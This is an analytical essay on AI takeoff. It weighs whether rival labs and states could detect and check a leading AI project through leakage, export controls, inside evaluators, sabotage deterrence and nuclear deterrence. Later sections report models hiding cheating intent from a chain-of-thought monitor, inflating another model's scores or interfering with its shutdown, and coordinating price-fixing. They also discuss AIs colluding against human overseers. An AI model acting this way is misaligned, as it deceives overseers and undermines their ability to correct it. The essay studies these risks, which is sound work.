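Suppose research pays off at the rate where r equals 1, so that each project's ability grows at a constant rate *g*. Call the leader's ability L and the follower's F. The follower also picks up a fraction λ of the gap each month through leakage:

dL/dt = g × L

dF/dt = g × F + λ × (L − F)

The gap between them then changes at the rate

d(L − F)/dt = (g − λ) × (L − F)

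The absolute gap therefore shrinks only if λ is larger than g. The relative gap, (L − F)/L, behaves differently. Its top half grows at the rate g − λ and its bottom half at the rate g, so the whole fraction shrinks at the rate λ:

relative gap after time t = relative gap at the start × e^(−λt)

Any leakage at all will close the relative gap eventually, even while the absolute gap is still growing.

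If ability doubles every eight months, g is about 0.087 a month. A follower that starts four months behind has 71 percent of the leader's ability. If we set the leader's starting ability to 1, the absolute gap at the start is 0.29. The table shows the position a year later.

| λ per month | Follower's share of leader's ability | Absolute gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 percent | 0.83 | 4 months |
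| 0.05 | 84 percent | 0.45 | 2 months |
| 0.10 | 91 percent | 0.25 | 1.1 months |

When λ is 0.05, the lag halves but the absolute gap grows by more than half. The absolute gap shrinks only in the last case, the only one where λ is above g. Which gap matters depends on the contest. The ratio might matter between two armies of similar quality, while a task that needs a fixed margin of skill, such as breaking a particular defence, might depend on the absolute gap.

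The growth rate doesn't affect how fast the relative gap closes. At a λ of 0.05, the gap takes about 14 months to halve, whether ability doubles every year or every month. But a faster takeoff ends before leakage has narrowed the gap much.

Nobody has measured λ, and it would not stay constant, because the leader can tighten its security when it sees others catching up. The calculation also assumes that the follower immediately absorbs what it learns, that the leader's secret models leak as easily as its public ones and, most importantly, that both projects have the same hardware.

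### What limits catching up in 2026

Of the leader's resources, chips are the hardest for rivals to copy, buy or steal. In an Epoch AI dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, the United States had roughly 75 percent of the total performance in early 2025 and China had 15 percent. Companies owned about 80 percent of the total, up from 40 percent in 2019. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI computing, so the shares are approximate, but the United States clearly had several times as much as China.

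A follower with a fifth of the leader's chips would improve a fifth as fast by its own research, if everything else in the equation stayed the same. Leakage would then stop it from falling behind for ever, but would not close the gap. The follower's ability would settle at a fixed share of the leader's:

share = λ / (leader's own growth rate − follower's own growth rate + λ)

With the leader doubling every eight months and λ at 0.10, the follower settles at 59 percent of the leader's ability, a lag of about six months. That matches the best guess for Chinese developers, but the match proves little, because λ is invented and no single developer has all of its country's chips. If leakage falls, halving λ to 0.05, the share drops to 42 percent and the lag grows to about ten months. A follower can therefore hold a steady position for years and still depend heavily on leakage that someone else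 can stop.

In November 2026, the United States began to test how fast rivals can copy or buy what the leader has. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a new Commerce Department rule and a simultaneous effort by American developers to stop practices that Chinese companies had long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rule restricts access to overseas data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation. Together these measures were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and holding up work at DeepSeek.

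Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Even if each new model were as close to the leader at release as before, a 12-month interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag.

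A company short of chips has more reason to distil other companies' models, and successful distillation makes export controls less effective. Anthropic argues that rapid Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, because much of it came from American models. It adds that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so the controls limit that too. The November measures should help show how much of the progress was independent. If Chinese developers keep pace during 2027 with fewer chips and less access to American models, Anthropic will have overstated its case.

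Leading developers also protect their methods. Anthropic looks for accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests, shares signs of distillation with other companies, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Moonshot's later requests tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, which suggests that the finished answers were not enough. The most effective defence is to use a model only internally, as Anthropic did for a time with its strongest models, because rivals then can't distil it without getting inside the company.

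Governments could also restrict open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and that a major American laboratory returned to releasing open weights during the same six weeks. A ban could not recall models already downloaded. It would do little to the leaders, whose best models are closed, and would mainly hurt smaller companies and countries that rely on open models to keep up. A government that wanted many parties able to check a leader would have to weigh that harm against the danger of giving the same models to criminals.

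### Which routes would still work during a takeoff

In a takeoff lasting months, the leader would probably speed up before its rivals. Suppose a follower is four months behind when both are doubling their ability every eight months. The leader then starts doubling every month, while the follower's own efforts still double its ability every eight months. Without leakage, the follower would fall from 71 percent of the leader's ability to about 2 percent in six months. With λ at 0.10, it would still have about 15 percent, but the leader would be nearly seven times as able.

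Delay also limits the value of copying. If the leader's capability doubles every month and a method takes three months to reach a rival, it will be an eighth as good as what the leader has by then. Weights that are a week old would be about 85 percent as good. The table gives rough judgments of how well each route would work.

| Route | What a rival gets | Likely delay | Value in a takeoff lasting months |
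|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods | Months | Low, since the leader would probably stop publishing |
| Hiring | Methods and experience | Weeks to months | Some near the start |
| Another developer's open weights | A complete but weaker model | Days | Helps followers catch one another |
| Buying access | Use of the leader's model | None | High until the seller cuts it off |
| Distillation | Some of the leader's skills | Weeks | Moderate while the leader keeps selling |
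| Stealing weights | The leader's complete model | Hours or days, for a thief already inside | High, if the thief has enough chips |
| Building data centres | Computing power | Years | None |

Rivals would learn less by hiring the leader's engineers as AI took over the research. An engineer who leaves a laboratory today knows why its methods work. If thousands of AI agents had designed the latest model in a fortnight, the engineer might know little more about it than an outsider.

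Buying is the easiest route and gives the least independence. A rival company can rent the leader's best public model for its own research, which may give it most of the speedup the leader gets. But the leader can keep a better version for itself, watch what its customers do, and end the service at any time, so rented access does little to help a rival restrain it. A government can also end the service, as happened in June when an export-control order took Fable 5 offline.

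Theft is the only route that could give a rival the leader's full ability within days and without the leader's consent. But a rival with a fifth of the leader's chips could run only a fifth as many copies, and those copies would soon be out of date. To keep up, it would need continuing access to the leader's systems, or enough computing power to improve the stolen model at a similar pace. Spies also take time to get inside a company, so a state that started only when it noticed the takeoff would probably be too late. An agreement to slow down would give rivals more time to copy, buy or steal what the leader has.

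Copying helps least if the leader has lost control of its AI. A rival that steals the weights, or trains closely on the AI's outputs, may copy both the AI's abilities and the flaw that made it uncontrollable. The rival would then have a second AI that nobody can control, instead of a way to restrain the first.

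## Whether near-equal rivals could stop a leader

Suppose several rivals have stayed within a few months of the leader and still control their own AI. To stop a breakout, they must notice it, work out who is behind it, agree to act, and still have a way to act. The table gives rough judgments of how long each step would take.

| Step | What rivals need | Time if they have prepared | Time if they have not |
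|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A view of the leader's private models and research | Days or weeks | Months, or until the leader acts openly |
| Attribute | Evidence of which project it is and whether its staff still control the AI | Days | Weeks or months |
| Agree | One government willing to act alone, or a coalition with a plan | Days | Months, or never |
| Act | Defences, weapons, or a hold over the leader's supplies | Hours or days | Months or years |

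Each step mostly has to wait for the one before, so the delays add up. If rivals take six weeks to notice a takeoff, three to attribute it, five to agree on a response and two to act, the total delay is sixteen weeks. A leader that doubles its ability every month would by then be nearly thirteen times as able as when it started, and a plan that would have worked in the first week may no longer work.

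### Noticing a breakout inside a company

Outsiders mostly learn how good AI systems are by testing the ones that companies release. They can't test a model that the leader keeps for its own research. Meanwhile, the leader's older products keep selling, its public scores stay close to everyone else's, and its data centres, already busy, use about as much electricity as before. Customers might notice that the company has less computing power to sell them, but such shortages have many ordinary causes.

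Testing before release helps only a little. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the British government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the launch. Such a test gives useful warning of a new product, but a developer can spend months using a model it never sells to help design the next one.

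Companies sometimes volunteer a warning. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of cyber danger. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. The announcement gave governments some notice, but they depended on OpenAI choosing to make it. A company seeking total dominance would have the strongest reason to withhold such a warning.

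Outside evaluators working inside the companies are a better safeguard. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the non-profit evaluator METR much the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

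The arrangement at Anthropic seems more likely to reveal a breakout, because the first signs could appear anywhere, including the research schedule, the allocation of computers or a conversation at lunch. An evaluator who studies only one model's behaviour might miss them all. Delays also matter more in a takeoff than they do now. If the leader's ability doubles every month, a report published a month late describes a system half as capable as the current one. And neither company has let in a rival's own people, so officials in Beijing would have to trust an American organisation's report after an American company had checked it for secrets.

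Two governments could see all the same evidence and still disagree about who was ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI ability the way one counts planes or missiles.

### Attributing it and agreeing to act

Rivals may see the effects of a breakout before they find its source, especially if the first effects are computer intrusions. The American government took almost four weeks to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The SolarWinds intrusions went unnoticed for many months before they came to light in December 2020, and the government then took about four months to formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service.

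Unlike in those cases, rivals facing a breakout must also work out whether anyone is in charge. They can threaten a company that is using its AI to seize power. But if the company has lost control, threatening its staff achieves nothing, because they cannot make the AI back down, and they are potential allies.

The leader's own government can usually act fastest because it needs no other country's consent, as the American order against Fable 5 showed in June. But that government might back the leader instead, and other states would then have to act against both.

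The leader could also try to make a separate deal with each rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits if China accepted limits on AI. Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid a desperate last-minute attack. Such an offer would also make a coalition against the leader hard to maintain, because each member would fear that another was about to accept.

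### Means that might still work

| Means | What it might stop | How quickly it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted defence | Hacking, theft and the spread of a runaway AI | Weeks or months, so best done early | New kinds of attack |
| Nuclear and conventional deterrence | Open attack or coercion | At once, if forces are ready | A disarming strike, or a takeover without an open attack |
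| Denial of chips | The leader's growth | Months or years | A large existing stock |
| Denial of power | The leader's computing | Hours, if the local government acts | Private generators, or copies elsewhere |
| Sabotage | Training and research | Days, after long preparation | Better security |

AI already helps defenders. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of its own research platform for faults, and fixed several real ones. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, without a comparable rise in attacks. But it also quotes a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. A hospital, for example, has to be sure that a repair won't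 shut down its wards.

Two months later the same agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that they exploited only familiar weaknesses, so ordinary precautions would have prevented many of them. Power grids and water systems are harder to protect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that these systems can run for years with known flaws because their operators cannot stop them for repairs or the software's maker has gone out of business. Good defence also only delays the danger, because the leader can keep improving.

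Nuclear deterrence is more likely to survive a small lead, because an attacker has to destroy nearly every weapon. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and the leader's AI gives the leader a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the leader would sink all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent per submarine, it would face about a one in ten chance of retaliation. The chances may not be independent, though, since a single advance in detection could expose the whole fleet.

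Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about that, and about AI that locates mobile launchers or makes missile defence nearly perfect. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried. Rendall and colleagues cite his argument that countermeasures could thwart these methods even if a superintelligence used them. They add that a groundless fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

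The larger weakness of nuclear deterrence is that it works best against open attacks. Few presidents would risk their cities over a training run in someone else's data centre, and the leader in AI would know this. A threat to use conventional forces is easier to believe, but it still needs a target and a provocation that the public can understand.

Denying the leader new chips works slowly because the chips it already owns keep running. Cutting off its electricity is quicker, but usually only the government that controls the territory can do that without an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless their supplier regularly renews a digital licence. They think a firmware update could add this feature to existing designs. Withholding a licence would then be almost as quick as cutting the power, and it would work across borders. But governments would have to install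 the system before a breakout, and whoever issued the licences would gain great power over everyone else.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is best known for proposing that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would disable the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try.

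They argue that rivals could not tolerate such an attempt, because a state that kept control of its superintelligence could dominate them and one that lost control would endanger everybody. Rivals could escalate from spying to secret interference with training, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally to wider hostilities. The authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

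Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the superpowers, because an AI project is much easier to damage than to protect. A data centre above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere before it was finished. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the steps of escalation clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers. They see the standoff as a way to gain time and do not expect it to last for decades.

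The plan makes the third step much easier because a rival can act without a coalition. If five rivals each have an independent 40 percent chance of acting against a real breakout, the chance that at least one acts is 92 percent. But a single mistaken government could also attack a harmless project. If each of the five has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one such attack is 41 percent.

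Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are sympathetic to deterrence but doubt that it could do more than slow AI down. Progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on any one enormous data centre, so developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier with smaller or scattered sites. They also question whether cyberattacks would keep working. A state-backed project could use huge numbers of AIs to repair its software, leaving its rivals with physical attack, which was supposed to be a last resort.

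Timing is another difficulty. Under MAIM, a country has to attack first, based on its judgment about another country's private research, whereas in nuclear deterrence it retaliates after an unmistakable attack. If it waits until it is certain, the leader may no longer be vulnerable, but if it acts sooner, it may start a war over a false alarm.

The proposal has only modest historical support. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that Bertrand Russell suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. Hendrycks and his colleagues also offer the computer worm Stuxnet as a model of secret sabotage, but it damaged Iran's centrifuges without ending the country's nuclear programme. States have often considered stopping a powerful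 rival by force and then decided to live with it, and they might do the same with AI.

### How large a decisive lead must be

All these means would be less dependable if a small lead were enough to overcome them. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought, which they call the dominance doctrine, that expects it to be enough. On this view, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's advantage helps it gain a bigger one. The leader then has its AI design weapons and run the factories that make them, until it can disarm its rivals easily and with little risk. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it.

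The first half of this argument holds only if research is productive enough for growth to keep accelerating. Amadori and colleagues quote an early forecast of the same kind from a pitch to investors, in which Anthropic expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. The forecast has not done well so far, since Moonshot's November model was only about two months behind the best closed models at release. But it was about later rounds of training, so it could still come true.

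Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a leader would need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals. In their example, AI passes through numbered levels of ability, and a leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. They cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength will still depend on having many important weapons, such as drones. These must be manufactured, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a very fast takeoff makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state has the decisive advantage.

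They use this to argue that states should not race, and give a table of payoffs. Each side scores 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, the side that holds back scores 0 and the racer scores 3, which they lowered from 4 because winning may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these figures racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so a government unsure of its rival would have reason to race. Their case therefore depends more on their other argument, that one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

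The two positions are easier to compare if we ask how long only the leader would have a given ability. If a follower is two months behind and keeps pace, the leader has each new ability to itself for two months. A cyberattack might take hours or days, so two months could be plenty. A missile shield or a large fleet of drones would take years to build, and by then the follower would have the designs too. A small lead is therefore most dangerous when an important ability arrives suddenly and the leader can use it without building anything.

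### The network that GPT-5.6 Sol never cracked

Hacking may be such an ability. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier test networks, but not into this one. GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

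GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, so we can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate there is at least 78 percent. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced.

The success came soon after the failure. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and announced its concerns about GPT-6 Astra in August. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said officials had not expected any model to solve Zero Energy until 2027. A rival one model behind would have had none of this ability, at least under the test's conditions.

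The same two models look much closer on other tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard hacking challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. Results on the AI Security Institute's easier network did not show such a sharp jump either. When Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that network, in April 2026, the institute reported that it had succeeded in only three of ten attempts and had finished 22 of the 32 steps on average. The sharp threshold on Zero Energy comes partly from counting only complete success on a long task. The threshold is still real, since a defender also cares mainly about whether the attacker gets all the way in.

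Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of the test. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions. However, the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the Astra models can probably do more than it saw.

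The test's most important limit is that Zero Energy had automatic protections but no security team watching for intruders and responding to them. It therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped notice or kept their access. Near-equal rivals would have such teams, equipped with their own AI. A more informative experiment would set GPT-6 Astra against defenders using GPT-5.6 Sol. If the defenders usually won, being one model behind would matter much less than the Zero Energy scores suggest.

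### Whether rival AIs would act for people

This section has so far treated the rivals' AIs as tools that do what their owners want. Yudkowsky has long warned that very advanced AIs might not. If many AIs have aims that differ from people's, they may gain more by dealing with one another than by serving their owners. He expects such AIs to be able to make reliable promises to one another by reasoning about one another's code. People cannot prove their intentions this way, so the AIs could divide the world among themselves and leave humanity out. Using one AI to guard against another would then fail when it was most needed.

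Drexler argues that people can make such bargains between AIs difficult by giving the AIs different designs, training and tasks, wiping their memories between jobs, and limiting what they can send to one another. An AI that proposed a plot would not know whether it was talking to a willing partner or being tested by its overseers. AIs with different aims would also have to agree on how to share the gains, and any of them might do better by reporting the others.

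Overseers are more likely to learn of a plot if the AIs involved decide independently whether to report it. If a plot needs 50 AIs and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. But copies of one model would probably all make the same choice. If the 50 AIs are copies of only five models, and all copies of a model act alike, the chance falls to 23 percent. Even models from five different companies may not decide independently, because the companies train them on similar data and sometimes on one another's answers.

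In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some AIs reported on other AIs and some colluded with them. In March 2025 OpenAI found that an older model, GPT-4o, could catch a stronger one cheating at programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. GPT-4o detected 95 percent of the cheating this way, but only 60 percent when it saw just the stronger model's actions. When the researchers trained the stronger model not to express thoughts of cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. A weaker AI can therefore help expose a stronger one, as long as the stronger one's written reasoning reveals what it intends to do.

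In a 2026 study, researchers at the University of California gave leading models tasks that would lead to another model's deletion. Some inflated that model's test scores or interfered with its shutdown, though nobody had asked them to protect it. In another experiment that year, the testing company Andon Labs had AIs run competing vending businesses in a simulation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices and steered them towards expensive suppliers while keeping its own good ones secret.

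These were artificial situations, and the models in them had no prospect of taking over anything. They are weak evidence about bargains between superintelligences, but they count against assuming that one company's AI will report another's. This matters for MAIM because Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AIs as inspectors that could check a rival's data centre without revealing its secrets. Inspectors built from the same model as the system they inspect would be a poor choice. Rivals could use several different models and have people plant violations to see which ones the inspectors report.

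### When widespread proto-AI is a real check

The chance that rivals use their technology in time is the product of four chances: that they notice the takeoff, attribute it to the leader, agree on a response and still have means that work, each given the ones before. For a two-year takeoff with good evaluators inside the leading company, one might guess 90, 90, 60 and 70 percent, which gives about 34 percent. For a secret three-month takeoff, one might guess 50, 80, 30 and 50 percent, which gives 6 percent. These figures are only illustrations, but most of the difference between the two results comes from noticing and agreeing, and neither depends much on how good the rivals' AI is.

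Widespread proto-AI is a real check on a leader if the takeoff lasts longer than these steps and rivals have already used their AI to repair the systems that the leader would attack. The rivals also need AI that runs on their own chips, comes from several designs, and remains under human control. Proto-AI works best alongside older forms of power. If the leader still needs foreign suppliers and cannot disarm its rivals' nuclear forces, the rivals' AI only has to keep their grids, communications and weapons working long enough for threats to cut off supplies or retaliate with nuclear weapons to be effective.

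Near-equal rivals provide little check on a leader if the leader keeps its best models hidden, if one new ability lets it disable its rivals within days, or if their AIs share a flaw that makes them side with the leader's AI. The number of companies using AI is also a misleading guide to how many rivals the leader has, because many of them only rent the leader's model.

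## What a transition with many comparable actors would look like

If rivals can check a sudden takeoff, the world reaches superhuman AI with dozens of companies and governments too evenly matched for any of them to dominate. Hanson expected something like this and preferred it to a fight for control. Yudkowsky thought it was unlikely, and that it would be abhorrent if it lasted.

### Hanson's global takeoff

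In this future, AI improves very fast, but everywhere at once. AIs and their owners trade knowledge and skills, so a better chip design or research method soon helps everybody who can pay for it. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky summarised the forecast as growth that would still look like compound interest, but with a much shorter doubling time. In *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about an economy run by uploads, Hanson suggested that world output might double every month or so, instead of every 25 years.

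The gains would spread mainly through ownership. A company with the best AI designer still buys electricity, chips and data from other firms, whose shareholders profit when it does well. Hanson observed in the 2008 debate that most conflicts today take place within "systems of peace and property", where winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. He hoped that firms making uploads would let themselves depend on one another because each expected the rest to do the same. Dependence would also make a secret takeover harder. Hanson argued that the less local manufacturing is, the more trouble an AI would have building the equipment it needed unnoticed. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with good social skills could explain away or bribe its way past almost anything.

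*The Age of Em* is much more pessimistic about wages. Employers would copy the few hundred most productive people many times, and the copies would compete for the same jobs. Suppose an uploaded lawyer earns $60 an hour and costs $15 an hour to run. Anyone with a spare computer can make $45 an hour by running another copy, so people keep making copies until the wage is close to $15. If computing costs halve every two years, the wage falls to about 47 cents an hour after ten years. That would cover an upload's computer, but a human couldn't live on it. Hanson expected uploads to be poor and to work most of the time, though he thought most would find their lives worth living, as poor people usually have.

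Humans would have to retire and live on their investments, which could go very well for those who had any. Suppose people start by owning everything, the economy doubles every four weeks, and people spend enough of their income that their wealth doubles only every five weeks. After a year they are about 1,350 times richer but own only 16 percent of the economy, and after two years less than 3 percent. Anyone who starts with nothing would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

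Even after uploads became the majority, they might let a shrinking class of idle humans keep its property. Hanson pointed out that workers today don't kill pensioners and take their savings. Uploads would rely on the same courts and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, and robbing one group of owners would make every other owner nervous. This argument is reasonable as long as humans and uploads share one legal system. It is weaker if uploads can write laws that protect themselves and exclude humans, as many societies have done to people without power.

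### A country that no one can invest in

Yudkowsky's first objection was that humans would be left out of the improvement even if AIs shared everything with one another, because nobody can install a better method in a brain the way an AI can copy one into its own code. He wrote that in Hanson's economy "the humans are like a country that no one can invest in". He thought uploads would have nearly as much trouble. A brain is a huge tangle of undocumented code that was not designed to be upgraded, and employers might not trust it when more reliable minds were available.

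Economists' standard answer to such fears is the law of comparative advantage. Even someone who is better at everything gains by handing over the tasks at which their advantage is smallest, so there should always be some work for the less able. Yudkowsky replied that, by this theorem, unemployment shouldn't exist. It does exist because taxes, training, supervision and the risk that a stranger does the job badly can outweigh the gains from hiring. If an AI needs one second for a job that takes a person an hour, it gains by hiring the person only if doing so takes less than a second of its time. If explaining the task and checking the result takes ten seconds, the AI loses nine seconds each time.

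Comparative advantage implies that some trade is worthwhile at some price, but that price may be a wage too low to buy food.

So far the barrier between AIs and people has been lower than Yudkowsky expected, since models can produce explanations in ordinary language and people use them to do work they couldn't do before. But he was describing a later stage, when people would slow the work down. His objection is strong against the view that humans will keep earning wages. It is weaker against Hanson, who expected them to live on capital, since even a country that attracts no investment can own shares abroad.

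### Would rivals waste what they gained?

The second objection, in a post called "Singletons Rule OK", was that if many actors can each attack any of the others, they will spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence. If nobody enforces property rights in space, they will also race to seize it. Yudkowsky called this "burning the cosmic commons", a phrase from one of Hanson's own papers about colonists who use up whatever they find to reach the next star first. The greediest colonists would spread furthest, and eventually nearly everyone would be like them.

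He added that once somebody can run millions of captive minds on a private computer, preventing slavery requires controlling what everyone does with their computers. He concluded that a good future requires certain stable rules that hold everywhere, and that the obvious way to get them is a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

Hanson was more afraid of what people would do to create a singleton. He defined a total war as one in which each side believes the other will accept only complete victory, and argued that such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. If a project announces that its AI will take over the world, everyone else has a reason to attack it, even if the AI could never have succeeded. He compared this to a person who announces he will step on an ant but has badly underestimated what the ant can do. The prospect of a big new technology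 makes matters worse, because the losing side will welcome anything that could change the outcome and the winning side will fear it.

Yudkowsky objected that writing a computer program is not an act of war. He thought that whether one actor could take over depended on the technology, not on anyone's attitude. He asked what Hanson would do if he came to believe in sudden local jumps. Hanson first said that he would fight if he knew he was in a total war, and later that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. He also agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind.

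Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they seemed to. Yudkowsky would have settled for less than a single ruler. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, his fallback was for uploads to set up a kind of constitutional operating system that a majority vote could control. A treaty that many powers enforced together might supply the same rules. James Miller, another participant, suggested that they were talking about different periods, Hanson about the years after the first uploads and Yudkowsky about the eve of an intelligence explosion. Both could be right if a long time separated those periods.

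Hanson later described something close to Yudkowsky's fear. In a 2022 post collected in *Our Future*, he imagined two civilisations expanding through space until they meet. Neither knows how strong the other will be, so each taxes its interior for ages to build up weapons at the border. If both prepare equally well, most of the weapons are wasted, perhaps along with most of what either civilisation ever had. The conditions he listed as producing this outcome include leaders who plan very far ahead, military resources that are easy to move but hard to return to peaceful use, and defenders who have little natural advantage over attackers.

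The last condition is the most useful for judging a world of rival AIs. Today nearly two hundred states together spend 2 to 3 percent of world output on their armed forces, which is expensive but far from ruinous. Nuclear deterrence helps keep that figure down. If AI made attack much easier than defence, every state would have to spend more, and a state that fell slightly behind might have to strike early. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have seen shifts in power between states as a cause of war, and that countries losing ground may be tempted to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They also think AI could help keep the peace, for example by monitoring arms agreements and making it easier for states to commit to a promise.

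### Bostrom's route from many powers back to one

Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to worlds in which no project gets a decisive lead. He compared human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more valuable, but cars and tractors replaced them and made their work worth less than their feed. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s.

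Unlike horses, people can own capital. Roughly 30 percent of income had long gone to the owners of capital, and Bostrom expected this share to approach 100 percent once machines could do all the work. Because total income would also rise enormously, even a person with a modest pension fund could become rich.

With many comparable actors, copying digital minds could push average income down to subsistence. For most of human history, population grew until the average person could barely survive, and rich countries escaped because their economies grew faster than their populations. Digital minds could quickly reverse that. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but a population that doubled every day would grow that much in twelve days. Average income would then fall to the cost of keeping a mind running. Bostrom worried that competition would then favor the most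 efficient workers, who might not enjoy anything or even be conscious, in which case the economy could keep growing with nobody in it to benefit.

A government could forbid unlicensed copying, much as it controls the printing of money. But a neighbour with no such law would soon have a far larger workforce and perhaps a far larger army. Limits on copying would probably have to cover every major power, though an agreement on such limits would fall far short of putting them all under one ruler.

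Bostrom also doubted that a world of many powers would stay that way. A second technological leap, for instance from uploads to AI designed from scratch, could give one power a decisive lead even if the first had not. Groups of loyal copies, like the cartel Shulman described, could grow larger than any human organisation because their members would not quarrel over who benefits. Or the powers might merge by treaty to stop wasting money on arms, perhaps enforcing the terms with AIs that all of them had inspected.

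However, powers that could gain by merging have usually failed to do so, because each fears cheating and wants a larger share. An actor with a lead may also prefer a comfortable position to a risky bid for everything, though Bostrom thought an AI with unlimited aims would be less likely to hold back than a human government. His argument still implies that rivals who check the first leader might have to do the same to later ones. If each of five further big advances has a 10 percent chance of giving someone a decisive lead, the chance that nobody ever gets one is about 59 percent.

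### Losing influence without a takeover

In Hanson's scenario, humans keep their wealth as long as the law protects them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the law would keep protecting them. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved gradually, no AI plotted against anyone, and every AI did what its users asked.

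The argument starts from the reasons why economies and governments serve people. People control them partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can work without people. Labour has earned around 60 percent of American national income for a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, so firms mostly have to hire people and sell to people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the police content, because they might refuse an order to shoot.

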